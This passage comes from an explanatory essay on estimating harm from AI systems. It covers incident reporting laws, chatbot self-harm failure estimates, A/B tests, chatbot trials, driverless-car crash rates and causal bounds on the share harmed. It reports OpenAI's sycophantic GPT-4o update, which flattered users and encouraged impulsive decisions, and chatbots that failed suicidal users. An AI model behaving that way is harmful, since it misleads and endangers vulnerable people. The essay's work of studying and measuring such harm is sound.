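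The reporting duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. It moves the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties for them. The reporting duty is in Article 73, in Chapter IX, so it may already apply. But most of the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet, and many reports are unlikely before 2028.

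Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) gives their reporting deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For a death, a reasonable suspicion of causality is enough. Coverage is uncertain even for these providers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

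American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The term covers harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model "causing" death or injury, theft or alteration of model weights that leads to somebody being hurt, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Except for deception, these all require harm to have occurred, and the law has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood". New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

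Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that both state laws apply to only a few developers and that neither requires the reports to be made public. They found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the terms and could lead to federal reporting.

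The invented company probably wouldn't have to report to anyone under any of these laws. The EU's high-risk list includes credit assessment but not investment advice, and 20,000 separate losses are not the kind of catastrophe the American laws describe.

### Usage data: the case of self-harm conversations

Since the logs miss so much, some researchers start from the number of users instead. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, asked how often each year a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts, or fails to discourage them, in conversations where American users seek support over such thoughts or self-harm.

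A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were general stories, including one about statistics that OpenAI had published. The model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the general stories. The OECD monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

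They then built an estimate from usage figures:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms. From this the researchers put the number of weekly American users of all chatbots at 34 million at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
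2. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, that percentage gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also published figures on how often its models gave "undesired" responses in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers inferred a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.
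4. Multiplying month by month gives about 2.4 million failing conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of failures rose by two-thirds while the failure rate fell from 60% to about a third. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning use is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. Allowing for rough errors in their inputs, they give that label a probability of 59%, against 10% for a worsening trend and 32% for no clear classification.

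The trend is more reliable than the totals. If the true figure were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both years' totals would double and the ratio between them would stay the same. But OpenAI published that percentage only once, near the end of the period, and the researchers applied it to both years, so the tripling of relevant conversations reflects only the growth in users. The estimate would miss any change in how likely people in distress were to turn to chatbots during those two years. The 60% failure rate comes from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, and the rate in ordinary ones was probably lower. Character-based companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

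The individual cases in the log are mostly people who came to harm, whereas the estimate of 4 million counts bad replies, which users may ignore. Dividing 12 by 4 million therefore does not show that the log catches three cases in a million.

Neither number measures counterfactual harm. The estimate includes only people who were already seeking help with suicidal thoughts. Some of those who later hurt themselves would have done so without a chatbot. Others might have called a friend or a crisis line instead, so a bad reply could have caused their self-harm. Nobody has counted the harm that chatbots prevented. About 8 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025 got what OpenAI would consider a desirable response, and some of those responses may have kept a person alive. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI systems prevent.

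They also describe incident databases as giving "a hard lower bound" on harm. This is true for harm events if the entries are genuine and distinct, but not for counterfactual harm. The invented company's log proves that at least 3,000 users had a loss, but not that the feature caused any of those losses.

OpenAI's percentage also doesn't show whether ChatGPT causes harm. At 850 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.3 million people a week, and a critic can present them as people ChatGPT pushed towards suicide, while a defender can present them as people it had a chance to help. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how common suicidal planning is among similar people who don't use chatbots. Even that comparison could mislead, because lonely or desperate people may be more likely to start using one.

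Usage data have a great advantage over logs because they provide a denominator, but they usually lack outcomes. A chatbot company can see a conversation but not a later hospital admission, and if someone stops logging in, the company cannot tell whether they have recovered, switched to a rival or died. The invented company's usage data, with every loss known after 90 days, are much better than most real companies could produce without linking their accounts to outside records.

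### A/B tests

An A/B test, like the invented company's trial, avoids the problem of self-chosen use. A company running one compares how often people in each group return, how long they stay and how they rate the answers. But the test compares the new version of the product with the previous one, so it cannot reveal harm that both versions cause. It also covers only the outcomes the company chose to measure.

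The second limitation helps explain why OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company had run an A/B test before the release and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Such tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

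People tend to like being agreed with, so the behaviour that made the model dangerous also improved the measured outcome, and a larger test would not have helped. If the invented company judged its advice feature by user ratings, confident and flattering advice might score best, and the losses would come after the test had ended.

Even when a company measures harm, a short test misses some of it. If the losses in the example were spread evenly over 90 days, a two-week test would catch about a sixth of them. The real share is probably smaller, because bad investments take time to lose money.

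Rare harm is even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in losses from 4% to 5%, the company would need about 6,700 people in each group, but it would need about 2.4 million in each to detect a doubling from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. If a group of 100,000 people had no such event, the true risk could plausibly be as high as three in 100,000, or 3,000 people in a product with 100 million users. A claim that a test found no increase in serious harm is weak unless it includes the size of the increase the test could have detected.

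### Academic trials of chatbots

Academic researchers can choose better outcomes to measure than a product team would, and some have run randomised trials of chatbot use. The designs of these trials need careful reading because a study described as "randomised" may be only partly randomised.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The study randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

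The study's most widely repeated finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is not a randomised result, because the researchers assigned the mode and the topic but participants decided how much time to spend beyond a small daily minimum. Heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may use chatbots heavily, and randomly assigning mode and topic doesn't show which. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether chatbots make people lonely. It can show whether talking about personal matters leaves people lonelier than open-ended conversation does (slightly, it seems).

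In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, and put 104 others on a waiting list for comparison. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

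This is good evidence that the chatbot helped people like the participants more than waiting did. It is hard to apply to someone in crisis who uses a general-purpose assistant, and trials of this kind usually exclude people in acute danger. An average improvement of 3.5 points also does not show how many people got worse because of the chatbot. With about a hundred people in each group, a harm that affected one user in a thousand would most likely not have appeared.

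### Driverless cars, the best-documented case

Some AI systems, such as driverless cars, have much better records than others. California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report its collisions, and the state also publishes the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues used these figures to check how much one could learn from the AI Incident Database alone. They could not estimate levels of risk reliably by statistically correcting press reports, even after adjusting for delay and mileage. More than half the months in their series had no reported incident. They recommend that expert panels use such data to judge what stage a problem has reached, much as health agencies did with incomplete case counts during the pandemic.

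A rate per mile still needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the rate for human drivers. Driverless cars record their own crashes and their operators must disclose even minor ones, whereas human drivers often exchange details and drive off without telling the police. America's road-safety regulator estimates that the police never hear of about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that cause injury. Comparing the raw figures would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

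Analysts therefore scale up the figures for human drivers. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. For crashes with property damage only, the same calculation multiplies the count by 2.5. Suppose the police record two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless fleet has one. The fleet's rate is 50% lower before the adjustment and 66% lower after it. If only 15% of injury crashes went unreported in the cities concerned, the fleet's rate would be 57% lower. The fleet is safer under all three assumptions, but the size of its advantage depends on a national estimate that may not fit a particular city.

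In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used an adjustment of this kind for injury crashes. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A gap that large would be difficult to explain by under-reporting alone. The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason to check their choices, but the crash reports are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

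The Waymo result compares a fleet with a statistical average, without random assignment. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi with a careful driver. The result is also a net effect, so it does not rule out harm in particular cases. For example, a human driver might have avoided two reported incidents: one Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another caught fire after driving over a firework in San Francisco.

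### Questions to put to any dataset

The table applies the questions to the invented company's three sources.

| Question | Trial | Usage data | Incident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter? | A random sample of the million people | All million people | Anyone whose loss somebody reports |
| Who decides on the exposure? | The company, at random | Each person | Each person |
| Whose outcomes are missing? | People who drop out before day 90 | Nobody's, if follow-up is complete | 27,000 users and 27,440 non-users with a loss |
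| What is the denominator? | The number of people in each group | 300,000 users and 700,000 non-users | None, unless the company adds its usage figures |
| What is the alternative to the feature? | Whatever people do without it | The same, but for people who chose not to use it | None is recorded |
| Is the recorded event the harm itself? | Yes, a loss within 90 days | Yes, a loss within 90 days | No, a report of a loss |
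| Can one event appear twice, or one entry cover several people? | No, with one record per person | No, with one record per person | Yes, unless someone checks |
| How long after the event does the record appear? | Up to 90 days after the person enters | Up to 90 days after follow-up begins | Any length of time |
| Who judged the cause, and what could they lose by recording it? | Nobody has to judge individual cases | Nobody has to judge individual cases | Users or staff; the company may face claims |

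## Bounding harm from randomised tests and usage data

Suppose for now that the company knows about every loss, in its trial and outside it. In the trial, one group sees the financial advice on the home screen without asking for it, and the other group cannot open the feature.

### What the trial gives by itself

The trial's range of 1% to 5% for the share harmed comes from a simple count. Among a million people, 50,000 would have a loss with the feature and 40,000 would have one without it. The feature harms those of the 50,000 who are not also among the 40,000. If the two groups overlap as much as possible, that leaves 10,000 people. If they don't overlap at all, it leaves all 50,000. In symbols:

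max{0, P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1)} ≤ share harmed ≤ min{P(Y1=1), P(Y0=0)}

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The term P(Y0=0) appears because the feature can harm only people who would not have had a loss without it. They make up 96% of the population, so the term does not affect the bounds here.

When the two risks add up to less than 100%, the width of the range equals the smaller risk, which is 4% in the example. A harm that almost never happens without the system therefore gives a tight range. If only 0.1% of the control group had a loss, the share harmed would lie between 4.9% and 5.0%, and the company would hardly need more data. Dawid and Senn point out that the range shrinks to a single value only when the outcome is certain in one of the trial's groups, which is very unusual. Financial losses are hard to bound tightly because people often lose money for reasons unrelated to AI.

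Medical researchers often report how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome, and they usually calculate it as one divided by the net effect. Mueller and Pearl (2022) object in *Personalized Decision Making* that this is right only if the treatment never harms anyone. The equivalent figure for harm has the same fault. With a net effect of one percentage point, the calculation gives one person harmed for every 100 who get the feature, but the trial's results are consistent with anything from one in 100 to one in 20.

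### Adding the usage data

Dawid and Senn object to this kind of analysis, but they give the simplest way to add the usage data. They treat the choice a person would make as a characteristic that exists before the trial starts, like age. Random assignment then gives both trial groups the same mix as the population, with 30% who would use the feature and 70% who would not.

We can find the two missing numbers by subtraction. Without the feature, a million people would have 40,000 losses. Non-users would have 28,000 of these, so users must have the other 12,000. With the feature, a million people would have 50,000 losses. Users would have 30,000 of these, which leaves 20,000 for non-users.

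| | People | Losses with the feature | Losses without it | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300,000 | 30,000 (usage data) | 12,000 (by subtraction) | 18,000 | 30,000 |
| Non-users | 700,000 | 20,000 (by subtraction) | 28,000 (usage data) | 0 | 20,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (trial) | 40,000 (trial) | 18,000 | 50,000 |

For the last two columns, we apply the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds to users and non-users separately and then add the results. The share of people harmed is now between 1.8% and 5.0%.

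The table also shows why users have so many more losses than non-users. Without the feature, 12,000 of the 300,000 users would have a loss, which is 4%, the same rate as for non-users. The feature therefore causes the whole six-point gap. Among non-users, the feature would reduce losses from 28,000 to 20,000. It would prevent losses for at least 8,000 people, so monotonicity cannot hold in this population.

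Only the users' row matters for damage already done. Of the 30,000 users who had a loss, between 18,000 and 30,000 would have avoided it without the feature. Dividing this attributable count by 30,000 gives a probability of necessity (PN) between 0.6 and 1.

### The formulas

Tian and Pearl's formulas for the share harmed do the same calculation in one step. The lower end of the range is the largest of the four lower terms, and the upper end is the smallest of the four upper terms.

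| | Term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0 | 0% |
| Lower | P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) | 1.0% |
| Lower | P(Y=1) − P(Y0=1) | **1.8%** |
| Lower | P(Y1=1) − P(Y=1) | −0.8% |
| Upper | P(Y1=1) | **5.0%** |
| Upper | P(Y0=0) | 96.0% |
| Upper | P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0) | 70.2% |
| Upper | P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) + P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1) | 30.8% |

P(Y=1) is the risk of a loss when people choose for themselves, 5.8% in the example. Subtracting P(Y0=1) from it gives the extra losses among users, as a share of the whole population. Subtracting P(Y=1) from P(Y1=1) gives the extra losses that non-users would have with the feature, as a share of the same population. Each group adds to the lower end only if its figure is positive, so there are four possible totals. The upper terms arise similarly, because the number harmed in each group cannot exceed either the number who would have a loss with the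 feature or the number who would avoid one without it.

A gap between a trial's results and what happens under free choice can reveal harm even when the net effect is zero. Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in each group, while everyone survives when patients choose whether to take the drug. The drug must affect some people, because otherwise their choices could not have saved them. The company's revised feature had a 4% risk of a loss in both groups. If only 2% of people had a loss when free to choose whether to use it, the same reasoning would show that the feature harms at least 2% of the population.

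Tian and Pearl obtained their formulas with a linear programme that has eight unknowns, the shares of the four response types among users and among non-users. The bounds are sharp because the trial results and usage data are consistent with any number of harmed users from 18,000 to 30,000 combined with any number of harmed non-users from 0 to 20,000. Shu and Li's proof for treatments with several versions also divides people by the version they took. They note that usage data add nothing if people's choices are unrelated to their response types, since the data would then only repeat the trial results. Usage data can therefore narrow the range only when there is self-selection, which also biases a simple comparison of users with non-users.

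The same linear programme yields bounds on other quantities if the analyst changes only what it maximises and minimises, as Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, explain. For PN, Tian and Pearl's result is:

max{0, [P(Y=1) − P(Y0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(Y0=0) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1)}

In the example, the lower end is (5.8% − 4%) / 3% = 0.6. The second upper term is 9.6, so the upper end is 1. Useful bounds on PN require both datasets, because usage data alone do not show how users would have fared without the feature, and the trial alone does not show who would have been a user.

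This formula doesn't use the trial's group with the feature, so a company can bound the attributable count without pressing anyone to use the feature. It needs a random group of people who cannot use the feature and a full count of losses among everyone else.

### Why the trial's own ratio is too low

A common shortcut is to divide the net effect by the risk with the feature, which gives (5% − 4%) / 5% = 0.2. A company could use this figure to argue that its feature caused only one in five of its users' losses.

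The figure is the lower limit of PN for people who had a loss after being randomly given the feature, many of whom would never have chosen it. Giving everyone the feature would lead to 18,000 more losses among users but 8,000 fewer among non-users, so the trial shows only the net increase of 10,000, out of 50,000 losses. People who sue, however, are users, and at least 18,000 of the users' 30,000 losses would not have happened without the feature.

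Tian and Pearl constructed a lawsuit in which the shortcut's estimate is far too low. In a trial, 1.6% of patients die with a drug and 1.4% die without it, so the shortcut gives 0.125. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug, and terminally ill patients avoid it. Of those who choose it, 0.2% die, compared with 2.8% of those who avoid it. The deaths among patients who avoid the drug therefore make up 1.4% of all patients, equal to the trial's death rate without the drug. This means no one who chose the drug would have died without it, so PN is 1.

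Usage data offer a similar shortcut, (10% − 4%) / 10% = 0.6. This matches the correct lower end only because non-users have the same 4% risk as the trial's control group. If the two risks differed, the analyst would have to subtract the non-users' risk from the control group's, divide the difference by P(X=1, Y=1), and subtract the result from 0.6. Because P(X=1, Y=1) is only 3%, small differences in risk have large effects. With a control-group risk of 4.5%, the lower end would fall to 0.43. In the lawsuit, a control-group death rate of 1.45% instead of 1.4% would halve the lower end from 1 to 0.5.

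People deciding whether to start using a drug or a feature face a similar problem. Tian and Pearl describe a patient who has survived without a drug and wonders whether to take it. The death rate is 0.2% among patients who chose the drug and 1.6% among those randomly assigned to it. This patient's risk is between 0.2% and 3.1%, and neither death rate is the right figure for it. For someone who has neither used the financial feature nor had a loss, the equivalent range is 0% to 3.0%.

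### Why the upper end rarely moves

The usage data raised the lower end from 1.0% to 1.8% but left the upper end at 5.0%, which is typical when harm is rare.

The upper end can fall only if, among either users or non-users, more people would have a loss with the feature than would escape one without it. That group's risk of loss with the feature and its risk without it must therefore add up to more than 100%. A million people would have only 50,000 losses with the feature and 40,000 without it, so such a group must have fewer than 90,000 members. The feature would need to be either very unpopular or almost universal, and the smaller group would need to be at high risk already.

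Suppose only 50,000 people used the feature, most of them deep in debt. Of these, 40,000 had a loss, and 30,000 would have had one without the feature. It could therefore have harmed at most the 20,000 who would have avoided a loss without it. Among people who didn't use it, 10,000 would have a loss with the feature, so it could harm at most 10,000 of them. The upper end would then be 30,000 people, or 3% instead of 5%.

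PN is even harder to bound from above. Its upper bound would fall below 1 only if fewer than 30,000 users would avoid a loss without the feature, and in the example 288,000 would. Combining a trial with usage data can therefore show that a system harmed at least a certain number of people, but can seldom show that it harmed only a few. A company that wants to show its product did little damage usually needs further assumptions or information about the users' characteristics.

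### Mueller and Pearl's drug example

Usage data can make much more difference when outcomes are less lopsided. In Mueller and Pearl's invented trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results for women are almost identical. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they choose it. Among women, 27% of those who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

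The same subtraction as before supplies the missing survival rates.

| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The trial alone puts the share of men whom the drug would save between 28% and 49%, and the survey alone puts it between 0% and 58%. The overlap of these ranges is just the trial's range. But analysing the men who choose the drug separately from those who avoid it gives a single value, 49%, because the drug saves 70% of the men who choose it. The drug would kill 21% of men, the figure at issue in the dispute with Sarvet and Stensrud, and all of them are among those who avoid it. Among women, the drug would save 28% and kill none. A doctor with only the trial results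 would have no reason to treat men and women differently.

Mueller and Pearl picked figures that produce single values, but real data are more likely to give ranges. The men in their example are implausibly good at choosing, since none of those who took the drug would have survived without it, and none of those who avoided it would have survived with it. Dawid and Senn keep the trial results but change the survey, so that 20% of people choose the drug and survive, 50% choose it and die, 10% avoid it and survive, and 20% avoid it and die. The drug would then save between 28% and 40% of people and kill between 0% and 12%, whereas the upper limits from the trial alone would be 49% saved and 21% killed.

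A range can still be enough to make a decision. Deja cites a vaccine example in which a health authority wants to start with the age group where vaccination would save the larger share of people. Based on a trial alone, this share could be anywhere from 20% to 57% for older patients and from 10% to 55% for younger ones, so it is unclear which group should go first. Records of what people chose can narrow the ranges to 20%–40% for older patients and 40%–55% for younger ones, which puts younger patients first.

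### The conditions for combining datasets

These results hold only if both datasets describe the same population and count the same outcome, and if the feature affects people the same way whether they choose it or the company assigns it.

Dawid and Senn consider the first condition very hard to meet in medicine. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. Although the two parts had nearly identical protocols, their patients differed at the start, and even the results for patients taking lumiracoxib differed between the parts. A trial and a set of ordinary patient records usually differ more than the two parts of TARGET did.

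A technology company can do better by drawing its trial at random from its own users. But it still has to use the same model version and the same months in both datasets, and it cannot let people opt in to the trial unless the usage data cover the same volunteers. If the trial attracted cautious people and underestimated the risk without the feature as 3% when it was 4%, the lower end of the attributable count would rise from 18,000 to 28,000. If the trial overestimated that risk by one percentage point, the lower end would fall to 8,000.

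The outcome must also have the same definition, time window and method of detection in the trial and the usage data. A company that checked bank records in the trial but relied on a survey for the usage data would be comparing recorded losses with self-reported ones.

The condition that assigned and chosen use have the same effect can fail even for drugs. Mueller and Pearl concede that the fears and expectations created by taking part in a study can change how patients respond. This is less of a problem in A/B tests, because people often don't know they are in one. If people ignore advice they never asked for, the range for the share harmed will be wrong, but the attributable count won't be affected, because the only trial figure it uses comes from the control group.

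If users pass the assistant's advice on to friends in the control group, who have no access to it, some of those friends' losses will also be due to the feature. The risk in the control group will then be higher than it would be without the feature, and the lower bound on the attributable count will be too low.

### When two datasets cannot both be right

Some combinations of data are impossible under these conditions. The trial results must satisfy two inequalities:

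P(X=1, Y=1) ≤ P(Y1=1) ≤ 1 − P(X=1, Y=0)

P(X=0, Y=1) ≤ P(Y0=1) ≤ 1 − P(X=0, Y=0)

In the example, the trial's 5% loss rate with the feature lies between 3% and 73%, and its 4% rate without the feature lies between 2.8% and 32.8%, so the datasets are compatible. They would not be if only 2% of the trial's control group had a loss. That would mean 20,000 losses per million people without the feature, but non-users alone have 28,000, so users would need to have −8,000. Dawid and Senn conclude that if sampling error or bias cannot explain such a result, one of the conditions has failed.

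Passing this check is only weak evidence, because control-group risks of 3% and 5% would both pass, even though one would raise the lower end of the attributable count by 10,000 and the other would reduce it by 10,000.

Mueller and Pearl's two datasets on men are only just consistent with each other. In the survey, 49% of all men chose the drug and survived, and in the trial, 49% of the men who got the drug survived. If 480 of the 1,000 men given the drug in the trial had survived instead of 490, the datasets would contradict each other, and chance alone would produce 480 or fewer survivors about one time in four. Dawid and Senn show that, except in trivial cases, the combined range shrinks to a single value only when the data lie exactly on such limits. An analyst who gets a single value from real data should therefore first check whether the datasets can validly be combined.

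### Tests that randomise only the offer

In most A/B tests of a new feature, the company makes the feature available to a random group, whose members decide for themselves whether to use it, and hides it from another group. In the example, 5.8% of people with access would have a loss, compared with 4% of those without. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is the effect of making the feature available. The net effect of using it, for the population as a whole, is one percentage point.

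Balke and Pearl's method for trials with imperfect compliance applies to these tests. It divides people into those who always use the feature, those who never do, those who use it only if offered it, and those who use it only if not offered it. Combining these four groups with the four response types gives 16 groups whose shares are unknown, and a linear programme finds the bounds. The method assumes that the offer is random and can cause or prevent a loss only by changing whether someone uses the feature.

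If nobody in the control group can open the feature, the company's offer-only test gives the same bounds on past harm as the full trial combined with usage data. PN is between 0.6 and 1, and the attributable count is between 18,000 and 30,000. The test gives almost no information about how the advice would affect non-users, because none of them gets it, so the net effect of giving the feature to everyone could be anywhere from −1 to +69 points. An ordinary A/B test with complete follow-up is therefore good enough for estimating past harm but nearly useless for deciding whether to turn the feature on by default.

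If people without the offer can still find the feature, the test is weaker. Suppose the company shows a banner to a random half of its customers, and use rises from 30% to 40%. The company learns little about how the 30% who would use the feature anyway would fare without it, or how the 60% who ignore the banner would fare with it. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) shows that filling in the best and worst outcomes for these two groups gives exactly Balke and Pearl's bounds, provided the offer never discourages anyone from using the feature. The range for the net effect is then as wide as the share of people whose use the offer does not change, here 90 percentage points. A company that wants useful bounds should vary access to the feature, since a banner changes too few people's behaviour.

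In Balke and Pearl's example, which uses invented figures about free samples of the antacid PeptAid, the range for the net effect was only eight points wide. But 64% of people without a sample took the antacid, compared with 31% of people with one. These figures imply that at least 63% of people would take it only if they did not get a sample, and at least 30% only if they did. So almost everyone's use depends on the sample, and most people do the opposite of what the firm wants. Real offers rarely have such large and perverse effects, so the example makes offer-only tests look more informative than they usually are.

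*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) extends the method to graded outcomes. With three grades, the lower and upper bounds on the share of people who do better minus the share who do worse each have 36 terms, or three if the offer never discourages use. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that information about people's characteristics can further narrow the bounds for offer-only tests.

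### Tests that assign some people and let others choose

A preference design produces trial results and usage data in one study. The version that Deja analyses randomly assigns people to use the treatment, go without it, or choose freely. For the financial feature, the company could show the advice automatically to one group, hide it from another, and let a third choose whether to use it. The three groups would have loss rates of 5%, 4% and 5.8%, and 30% of the third group would use the feature. All the figures in the formulas would then come from the same population over the same period.

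Researchers already run such studies. Deja mentions an online experiment on partisan media that randomly divided 7,298 Americans into a group assigned what to view and a group free to choose. For a technology company, the free-choice group costs nothing extra because it uses the product as sold.

Assigned use may not have the same effect as chosen use. People may do better because they are pleased to get what they wanted, or worse because they resent being denied it. The company could test this by asking another group whether they want the feature before assigning it at random. If assigned and chosen use have the same effect, about 10% of those who say yes and get it should have a loss, as among ordinary users.

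Asking people first also shows, without any subtraction, how would-be users fare without the feature. But people may not answer carefully. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) notes that if the answer doesn't affect someone's chance of getting the treatment, any answer serves them equally well. A free-choice group avoids this problem because people show their preferences by choosing.

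Some preference designs randomise too few people to be useful here. A partially randomised trial randomises only people who consent to random assignment. Brewin and Bradley proposed another design in 1989, which randomises only people who don't mind which treatment they get and gives everyone else their preferred one. This is kinder to participants and may be the only acceptable design when the treatment is unpleasant. But the people who most want the financial feature would always get it, so the study could not show how many of their losses would have happened anyway.

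## Allowing for harm events that were never reported

So far we have assumed that the company knows about every loss. In practice, it could follow up with everyone in a trial, but probably not with everyone else. Suppose that, outside the trial, it has only the incident log, which lists 3,000 losses by users and 560 by non-users.

### The worst case for missing outcomes

Manski's range for the homeless men in Minneapolis came from splitting a probability in two. Let R=1 mean that a person's outcome is on record and R=0 that it is not. Then:

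P(Y=1) = P(Y=1, given R=1) × P(R=1) + P(Y=1, given R=0) × P(R=0)

We can learn every term on the right from a large enough sample except P(Y=1, given R=0), the risk among people with no record. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* explains that, without assumptions, this risk could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values of the overall risk, which differ by P(R=0). *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* proves that this range is sharp.

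Suppose the company surveys its 300,000 users, 40% reply, and 10% of those who reply have had a loss. The share of all users who have had a loss is then between 4%, if none of the users who did not reply had one, and 64%, if all of them did. The same reasoning gave the earlier range of −29.8 to +70.2 points for the net effect from usage data alone, where the missing outcomes were those of the choices users did not make.

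Worst-case bounds are almost uninformative when response rates are low. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded, and 54.4% of those respondents supported Donald Trump. The worst-case range for Trump's support, which assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, runs from 0.7% to 99.4%.

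A log is even worse because it records only losses, not pensions that are fine. It shows that 1% of users had a loss but has no information about the other 99%, so the share of users with a loss could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. For non-users, the range is 0.08% to 100%. More reports would raise the lower bounds but leave the upper bounds at 100%.

According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds like these on surveys in the 1950s and abandoned them as too conservative.

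The usual alternative is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, so that people without a record have the same risk as people with one. Everyone in the log had a loss, so this assumption would imply that every user did. Treating the log as complete assumes instead that nobody outside it had a loss.

Worst-case reasoning is more useful for bounding the typical size of a loss. Missing losses can leave the average with no upper bound, but the median has one as long as fewer than half of the losses are missing. If the company traced 80% of the people with a loss, the median loss for all of them would lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the traced losses.

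### Wrong records and missing trial results

Records can also be wrong. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that an analyst who can put an upper limit on the share of bad records can often still bound the quantity of interest. The bounds depend on whether the errors are unrelated to the true values, as in "contaminated" data, or may be related to them, as in "corrupted" data.

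Suppose the company checks bank records for all its users, finds a loss for 10% of them, and knows that at most 2% of the records are wrong. If a software fault attached the wrong account to some users at random, the data are contaminated, and the true share of users with a loss is between (10% − 2%) / 98% and 10% / 98%, or 8.2% and 10.2%. If people who lose money are more likely to switch banks and leave an out-of-date record, the data are corrupted, and the true share is between 8% and 12%.

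Missing outcomes can undermine a trial too. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives Horowitz and Manski's range for the effect when outcomes are missing. The width of the range is the sum of the shares missing from the two groups. Suppose the company loses track of 1% of each group before day 90, and 5% of the remaining people with the feature and 4% of those without it have a loss. The net effect could then be anywhere from −0.01 to +1.99 points, so even with 99% follow-up, the trial could not quite establish that the feature raises the average risk. When harm is rare, a few missing people can outnumber the people harmed. The calculations below therefore assume that the company traces everyone in its trial.

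### Limits on the reporting rate

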